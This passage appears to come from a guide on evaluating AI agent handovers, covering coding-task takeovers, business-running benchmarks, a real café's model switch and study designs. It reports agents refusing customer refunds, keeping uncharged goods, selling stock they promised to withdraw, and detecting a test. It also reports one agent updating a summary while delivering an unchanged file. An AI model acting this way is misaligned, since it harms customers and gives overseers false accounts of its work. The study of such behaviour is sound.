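Some tasks end before the switch, and they tend to be the easy ones. The agent in the earlier example solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If it finishes every easy task within 30 steps and the owner changes agents at step 30, the successor receives only hard tasks. A successor exactly as good as its predecessor would solve about 30% of them, compared with the predecessor's 60% overall, so the handover would appear to have halved the success rate even though it had no effect.

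Ganz and colleagues therefore compare only tasks that were still running at the switch under all four kinds of record, and they score each model working alone on those same tasks. The adjustment matters. Opus 4.7 working alone solved 80.3% of the tasks that were still running at the early switch points, but 72.4% of those still running at the later ones. Neither figure involves a handover. (Haiku working alone likewise solved 60.7% of the tasks it handed to Opus but 54.6% of those it took over from Opus, because the two directions left different tasks running.)

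They also set the switch points separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, so that the later switches wouldn't involve mostly hard tasks. The results still describe only tasks that last long enough for someone to take over, so an owner can't apply these results directly to a whole workload.

### Correct requirements, little progress

Perhaps successors fail because nobody tells them clearly what the client wants. Wang and colleagues tested this on 37 takeovers from seven real projects, which included software, circuit boards and Word templates. Six combinations of model and software attempted each one:

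| What the agent received | Complete deliveries, out of 222 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the full message history (187 messages on average) | 11 | 4.95% |
| The request and only the relevant messages (about 9) | 6 | 2.70% |
| A correct statement of the requirements after the change | 18 | 8.11% |

Correct requirements produced seven more successes and left 204 failures, so poor records of what the client wanted can't be the main problem here.

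Agents scored much higher on the separate checks. With correct requirements, 96.4% of runs passed the build check and 91.0% passed the regression check, which tests whether earlier requirements still hold. Every project had already passed both checks at the handover and failed only the test of the requested change, so an agent that edited nothing would have scored 100% on both without understanding the project. The high rates are therefore weak evidence for Wang and colleagues' view that the agents could tell what to leave unchanged. Of the 219 projects that agents submitted, 184 passed and failed the same checks as they had at the handover. In one of these, the client wanted a battery connector moved to the other side of a circuit board. GPT-5.6 Sol updated the design summary but delivered a circuit-board file identical to the original.

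Low rates on these checks can also mislead, because a run that submits nothing counts as a failure. With the full message history, only 58.6% of runs passed the build check, but the failures may include missing submissions as well as broken projects. In a related experiment, agents received the correct requirements as they stood before the request and could ask for clarification instead of starting work. Their build rate was 60.4%, although 134 of the 136 projects they submitted could be built. The other 86 runs submitted nothing. Evaluators should report missing submissions separately from broken ones.

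The ReqMemBench benchmark requires the agent to write down its understanding of the requirements before it changes the project. This helps distinguish an agent that misread the history from one that understood it but failed to make the change. In the tests of understanding, no agent gave a completely correct statement of the updated requirements in any of the 312 cases where it had enough information to act. Agents still made 11 complete deliveries on tasks drawn from those same cases, so this standard is stricter than the work requires.

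### When a longer record hurts

In Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), GPT-4o-mini attempted command-line tasks, and other models took over the ones it failed. Their average success rate was 11.2%, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark. Part of that drop is probably due to keeping only the tasks GPT-4o-mini had failed, which are likely to be harder than average.

The comparison between records is more useful because it uses the same failed attempts throughout. Models did best when they received only the machine as GPT-4o-mini had left it, worse when they also received a summary of its actions, and worst when they received the full list of actions. *Recovery-Bench*, the accompanying paper, treats coping with what a failed attempt leaves behind as a separate ability. GPT-5, which did poorly from a clean start, came first at recovering.

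*ContinuityBench* tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both now old models, on ordinary attempts that the researchers interrupted, and average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%. A summary alone beat a summary plus the full history in 11 of 18 settings. If the two were equally good, the summary alone would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. This is decent evidence that a longer record isn't reliably better, but not that it is worse.

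*Handoff Debt* found the opposite. Every successor solved the most tasks when it had the full log. This may be because the predecessor and successors were models of similar size and the interrupted attempts hadn't necessarily gone wrong, whereas Letta's successors read the history of a weaker model's failure. Together with the results of Ganz and colleagues, this contrast suggests that a long record helps when the predecessor reasons at least as well as the successor, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. A long record might also strengthen acceptance bias, the habit of inferring the remaining work from what is already there.

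A record can also pass on the wrong goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated share portfolio and told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to favour low-emission companies. GPT-4o-mini gave in. Most newer models resisted the pressure when they started the portfolio themselves, but some of these gave in when they took over GPT-4o-mini's portfolio and transcript. In another version, most successors recognised the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but kept the low-emission shares they had inherited, unlike the human fund managers who sold off their predecessors' losing shares. A comparison with the frozen portfolio wouldn't penalise the agents for keeping these shares, because the frozen portfolio keeps them too.

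These successors inherited both the portfolio and the transcript, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the harm. Some of the harm came from the instructions. In a related test, GPT-5-mini consistently followed the profit goal once the prompt stated that its budget included shares it already held, but most other models improved little or not at all.

### Telling a bad record from a bad position and a weak successor

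An evaluator can separate these by changing one of them at a time. The results for the Claude pair already allow it:

| Agent | Files | Record | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Original | None | 79.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | Haiku's edits | None | 72.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | Haiku's edits | Haiku's transcript | 69.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Haiku's edits | Haiku's transcript | 60.7% |

Each row differs from the one above in only one respect. Haiku's edits lowered the result by 6.8 points, its transcript lowered it by another 3.2, and leaving Haiku in charge would have lowered it by a further 8.5. Opus therefore contributed +8.5 points compared with keeping the predecessor and −10 compared with starting again, and Haiku's edits account for about two thirds of that 10-point shortfall. For the GPT pair, the edits lowered the result by 4.0 points and the transcript by 12.2, so the transcript accounts for most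 of the drop.

The size of each step can depend on the order, because the parts interact. For example, Haiku's transcript might do less harm alongside better files. A full check would require testing all eight combinations of two positions, two records and two successors. With success rates near 50%, each combination needs around 200 runs before a 10-point difference is twice its standard error, or 1,600 runs in all.

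Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tried every pairing of nine models on short conversations. One model wrote all the replies except the last, and the other wrote the last. For predecessor $A$ and successor $B$, they measured the change $\Delta_{A\to B}$ in $B$'s score compared with a conversation that $B$ had written entirely by itself, and then fitted

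$$\Delta_{A\to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \varepsilon_{A,B}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect of a switch, $\alpha_A$ is the predecessor's influence on whichever model follows it, $\beta_B$ is how well the successor handles other models' conversations, and $\varepsilon_{A,B}$ is the remainder specific to the pair. This statistical model explained 70% of the variation on a question-answering test and 74% on an instruction-following test, so most of the effect could be attributed to the predecessor and successor separately. But $\beta_B$ measures more than skill at taking over. GPT-5-nano had a strongly positive value on the instruction-following test, perhaps because its own earlier replies were so poor that almost any other model's were better. The tests also covered only a single final reply, which is a much smaller job than running a project.

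A successor can fail to use a correct record. In the tests by Li, Maeda and colleagues, GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 57.9% of tasks when it received the complete history, and on 85.3% when it received the correct state of the task directly. The history contained the information, but the model did worse with it because it had to work out the current state for itself. Successors rarely disregarded a clear note. In 114 continuations where the notes explicitly recorded that the predecessor had already changed a customer's address, successors repeated the change twice, and those two errors are attributable to them.

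*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) isolates information in a similar way, by leaving the environment alone and showing the agent current information, outdated information or none. An evaluator could investigate a failed takeover like this:

1. Rerun the successor on the same files with a correct record. If it now succeeds, the record was at fault.
2. If it still fails, run it from a clean start. Success there points to the inherited files.
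3. If that fails too, give the clean start to another agent. If the other agent succeeds, the successor was too weak for the task. If nobody succeeds, the task may be too hard or the tests may be wrong.

Each step needs several runs, because a second attempt can succeed by luck even if repairing the record made no difference. Sometimes either a correct record or a clean start would have been enough, and stopping at the first success then attributes the whole failure to the record. Even when the record was clearly at fault, the predecessor may not be to blame, since the owner may have decided to pass on a summary and delete the log.

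## How can a takeover be judged when the operation cannot be rerun?

An evaluator can diagnose a failed takeover of a repository by rerunning it with better notes or from a clean start. The takeover of a shop or support desk can't be rerun, because a customer who leaves over a refused refund or a bad answer won't come back to try a different model. Live accounts can't be restored to their earlier state either, once somebody has paid a bill or written to a debtor. An evaluator can still study agents in simulated businesses, which are easy to restart, and can plan a real takeover so that there is something to compare it with.

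### Tests in which agents run a business

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers, haggles by email and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The only score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's description of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*.

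A low score can have causes other than poor business sense. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, and *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the model knew it was in a test and remembered from the published paper how the simulator sets demand. It suspected a trick when a supplier closed or a customer complained, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, uses real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses that they devised themselves, with $1,000 per business, and ran them without human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra won with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost about $203 per business, while Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost about $256.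 An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three, so a score based on profit over 77 hours mostly rewards not spending.

Anthropic chose an office shop for Project Vend partly because failure at such a simple business would be informative. Andon Labs' San Francisco store began with $100,000 and an agent that had to sign the lease, according to *World's first AI store manager* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a visit to a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

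AccountingBench tests whether models can close a business's books, which means finalizing each month's accounts. Penrose Labs, a New York team, built it from one year of a real business's finances. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* took the results as a sign that the popular models of the time weren't accurate enough for the job. Past books are easier to replay than a shop, because the bookkeeper's choices don't change old transactions. Mistakes still carry over from month to month, since March's closing balances are April's opening balances.

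Vending-Bench 2 and Make Me a Million-Bench start from nothing, so neither tests a takeover. Vending-Bench 2 would be easy to adapt. An evaluator could stop a run on day 180, save the cash, stock, emails and notes, and give copies to several successors and to a fresh instance of the predecessor. Nobody seems to have published such a version.

### What a bank balance leaves out

Suppose a successor takes over a shop with 50 in the bank and 30 in stock, and finishes the year with 80 in the bank. It has also let the stock run down to 15, left bills of 12 unpaid and put off fridge repairs that will cost 8. The bank balance rose by 30, but the shop's worth fell from 80 (50 + 30) to 75 (80 + 15 − 12 − 8).

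Agents in Vending-Bench 2 are told that unrealised profits don't count, so stock left in the machine on the last day adds nothing to their score. A sensible agent would therefore finish with an empty machine, which would be a poor start for whoever took over. In the September runs, Opus 5.5 refused refunds to customers, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Andon Labs found this by reading the agents' emails and reasoning. The balance alone would not have revealed it, because all of these actions either raise the balance or leave it unchanged.

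Lost customers are harder to count than unpaid bills because they mostly show up as sales that never happen. An owner can get some idea of the loss from the share of customers who return, or by continuing to measure for a few months after the agent leaves. However, those later results also reflect the next manager's work.

The balance also omits the cost of the agent. One simulated year costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. These fees hardly matter beside a balance of $15,000, but they matter a great deal at a Stockholm café where Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge. Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the model fees match or exceed the takings.

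### A real handover at a café

Andon Labs also changed the model managing the café, which opened in mid-April under Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and later switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In Petersson's talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), the company's co-founder said that the café had lost 6,000 (currency unstated) under Gemini and that GPT appeared to be doing better.

A chart of profit before and after the switch can't show how much better GPT did than Gemini, because the café's circumstances had changed by the time GPT took over. Gemini ran the café when newspaper coverage of the opening brought in unusually many visitors, but it also had the opening costs. By May, less than $5,000 of the original $21,000 remained, and much of the money had gone on one-time setup, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). *Researchers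 Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Gemini had also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. GPT could use any left at the switch instead of buying more.

Some of these differences favour Gemini and others favour GPT, so even the direction of the error is unclear. The date of the replacement wasn't random either, since Petersson linked it partly to Gemini's behaviour, such as agreeing to a 99% discount. A change made after bad results tends to look like a success.

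### Simulating from a saved copy

Andon Labs now copies its real businesses at a chosen moment and simulates what follows. The copy includes the agent's real history, so the agent is less likely to suspect it is being tested, at least for the first few turns.

Petersson used this on one of the company's AI-run radio stations, where Gemini had agreed to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. The team replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. (An agent that gives in 11% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing 25 times in a row.)

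OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* does something similar with conversations, an approach that would suit a support desk. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, kept the beginning of each and had a new model write the next reply. Across four releases of GPT-5 models, the method gave informative estimates of how often each model would misbehave after release. For one of the four, GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions before seeing the outcome.

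Both methods work best for a single decision. To compare a year's profit, the evaluator needs a year of simulated customers, because the shop's files don't show what the real customers would do next. The evaluator can check the simulation by starting it a few months before the handover, with the predecessor in charge, and seeing whether it reproduces the actual sales. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its results for the successor.

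### Running the agent without letting it act

The owner can let a candidate agent see the live orders, emails and sales figures and write down what it would do, while the old manager stays in charge. This needs only a log of both sets of decisions, puts no customer at risk, and should catch an agent that would give a 99% discount.

A test on the old manager's log can't show the result of any decision that manager didn't make. At the café, the team asked GPT to justify the opening hours. It found no sales outside those hours and concluded that they were the best ones, but the café had never opened at any other time. The candidate also starts each morning from a position the old manager created, so the test can cover only the first day of a three-week plan.

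### Switching the agent on and off

An owner with one shop can toss a coin each Monday to decide whether the agent or the old manager runs it that week. Seasons and price rises then affect both about equally.

When the agent and the manager run the operation in different weeks, one week can affect the next. If the agent spends 10 on stock that the manager sells for 16 the following week, the agent's week looks worse by 10 and the manager's looks better by 16. Counting the stock at every switch corrects for this, but not for changes in customers' habits. Customers who have learned that the agent gives discounts may wait for its next week to buy. Longer periods reduce these effects but leave fewer periods to compare.

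The method is also slow. Suppose weekly profit has a standard deviation of 10 and the agent adds 4 a week. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2 takes 50 weeks under each manager, or nearly two years in total. The method suits a support desk better, because most questions are closed within a day and hundreds arrive each week.

### Introducing the agent to 20 shops in stages

The owner of a chain can judge a takeover better by handing over a few shops at a time. In this invented example, an owner has 20 shops and draws lots to decide the order in which the agent takes them over, five at a time, at the start of quarters 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table gives the average change in a shop's profit from the previous quarter, in thousands of dollars.

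| Quarter | Five shops just handed over | Shops still waiting | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7 | +2 (15 shops) | +5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 (10 shops) | +2 | 2.7 |
| 4 | +9 | +4 (5 shops) | +5 | 3.2 |

Each row is a difference-in-differences estimate. In quarter 3 the new shops' profits fell, but the waiting shops' profits fell further, so the estimate is still positive. Quarter 5 gives no estimate because no shop is still waiting.

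The standard errors assume that one shop's quarterly change has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 5$. For $n_a$ shops just handed over and $n_b$ still waiting, the standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{1/n_a + 1/n_b}$. Some shops appear in more than one row, but drawing lots keeps the errors of the three differences uncorrelated, so the average and its standard error are

$$\frac{5+2+5}{3} = 4, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{2.6^2+2.7^2+3.2^2}}{3} \approx 1.6$$

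The agent therefore adds about $4,000 per shop in its first quarter, with a range of roughly $700 to $7,300 at two standard errors either way. The owner can be fairly confident that the agent helps, but not that it is worth a fee of, say, $3,000 a quarter.

Choosing the shops by lot is essential because, if the owner had sent the agent to the five worst shops first, much of the +7 might have been recovery from a bad quarter.

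Even with a fair draw, the formula's margin is too narrow because it treats the shops as independent. All the shops under the agent share one model, so one outage or one bad deal with a supplier can hit all of them in the same week. The estimate also assumes that the agent's work doesn't affect the waiting shops. If the agent negotiates cheaper coffee for the whole chain, the waiting shops benefit too, and the estimate leaves that benefit out.

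The 4 describes only the first quarter after a handover, when an agent may still be clearing out old stock or learning who the customers are. To measure the effect in later quarters, an evaluator has to compare the first five shops with those still waiting, and by quarter 4 only five are still waiting. If the evaluator also uses shops already under the agent for comparison, and those shops are still improving by 3 a quarter because of the agent, the calculation subtracts that 3 from the next group's result. A standard regression may make this comparison without anyone noticing.

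### Keeping some shops back

To keep some shops for comparison, the owner could leave, say, four with their old managers for two years. The owner could then see slow effects such as lost customers and neglected repairs. But if the agent is worth 4 a quarter per shop, the owner would forgo 16 a quarter by holding back four shops.

Those shops may not stay as they were, because a manager who knows that the other 16 have an AI in charge might work harder for a while or start looking for another job. Few owners of AI-run businesses have 20 units to divide up. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven vending machines and six models. With so few, the owner again has to look for a good blend of comparison shops, as in synthetic control.

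### When people and several agents share the work

All these designs measure the combined effect of everything that changed at the handover. At the café, that includes any change in how the baristas choose to treat customers, and a real store may also have several agents. Random timing can show that the combined effect is 4, but not whose work produced it.

A Shapley split among ten agents would need a result for each of 1,024 possible teams. In October 2026 Tritthart and Zehle (2026), in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, proposed a cheaper way to find out which agents to keep:

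1. Draw several teams at random from a pool of agents and give them the same tasks.
2. Have a language model compare the teams' transcripts on each task and give every participating agent a credit between −1 (harmful) and 1 (helpful).
3. Subtract the average credit for that task, so that nobody gains from an easy one.
4. Make agents with high credit more likely to appear in the next round, drop the weak ones, and repeat.

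The resulting teams solved 48.0% of tasks on the coding test BigCodeBench, compared with 42.7% for teams from a search that used only the team's score. They led in all three repetitions, but results within each method varied by about 5 points, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The result was clearer in a test where six of the ten agents in the pool had hostile instructions, such as to invent evidence. The method kept none of these six in any of its three final teams. Teams from a random search scored almost as well but included two hostile agents on average, so the score alone wouldn't have exposed them.

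This credit is useful for choosing a team, but it would be a weak basis for pay. The language model is given each team's score before it assigns credit, so it might simply give more to members of the winning team. Tritthart and Zehle don't treat the credit as a causal measure, and they cite Lu and colleagues' evidence that such judgements are unreliable. The method also needs several teams to attempt the same task. A support desk could arrange this with old tickets, but a shop could not.

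### Tracing a fault to the version that introduced it

Sometimes the owner only wants to know which agent introduced a particular fault. This is hard to answer when agents copy code from one another. For example, one agent writes a function that skips a safety confirmation, a second copies it, and a third copies the second's version and rewrites half of it. An audit then finds the problem in the third agent's code.

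In *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Yu and Cui (2026) trace such a fault backwards through saved versions. They find the earliest version of the audited program that has the fault, then search the other agents' archives for similar code. They replace the suspect function in the audited program with each candidate in turn and run a fixed set of inputs. If the program behaves exactly as before, including on inputs unrelated to the fault, the candidate is a likely source. They then repeat the search from the earliest match until they find nothing older.

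On 158 test questions in 85 constructed histories, this method identified the right agent and version 96.8% of the time. A search through every saved version without the step of starting again was correct 77.2% of the time, because it often stopped at an agent that had only passed the code on. Picking the most similar text was correct 20.9% of the time. The method also correctly identified all 23 cases in which the fault had started in the audited program.

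Those histories were simpler than most real ones. Each fault had a single origin, the auditor already knew which function to look at, and the main tests all used one kind of program.

### What to record on the first day

Yu and Cui had records of who copied what from whom and hid them from their method, to imitate systems in which nobody keeps such records. An owner who keeps them can just look up the answer. Most of the problems in this section are similar, in that a few notes at the handover would save a lot of guesswork later:

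- A copy of everything that can be copied, including databases, inboxes, price lists and code, along with the model version, instructions and tools of both the old agent and the new one. A later simulation has to start from this.
- A count of stock and equipment, with its condition and any overdue repairs, preferably valued by someone who works for neither manager.
- What the business owes, including unpaid bills, promised refunds, open complaints and discounts that regular customers have come to expect.
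- The predecessor's plans for the coming months, what it tried and gave up, and what it never tried, such as opening in the evening.
- Why the handover is happening, who chose the date, and whatever else changes in the same week.
- The reference policy, the measures of success and the date of the verdict, all fixed before any results come in. If several units are changing hands, the order drawn by lot belongs here too.
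- Who may decide what. From then on, a log should attach a person, or an agent and its version, to every decision, including decisions to leave something alone.

If there isn't time for all of it, the stock count and the predecessor's plans should come first. Nobody can go back and count the napkins a year later, whereas the bank will still have the statements.
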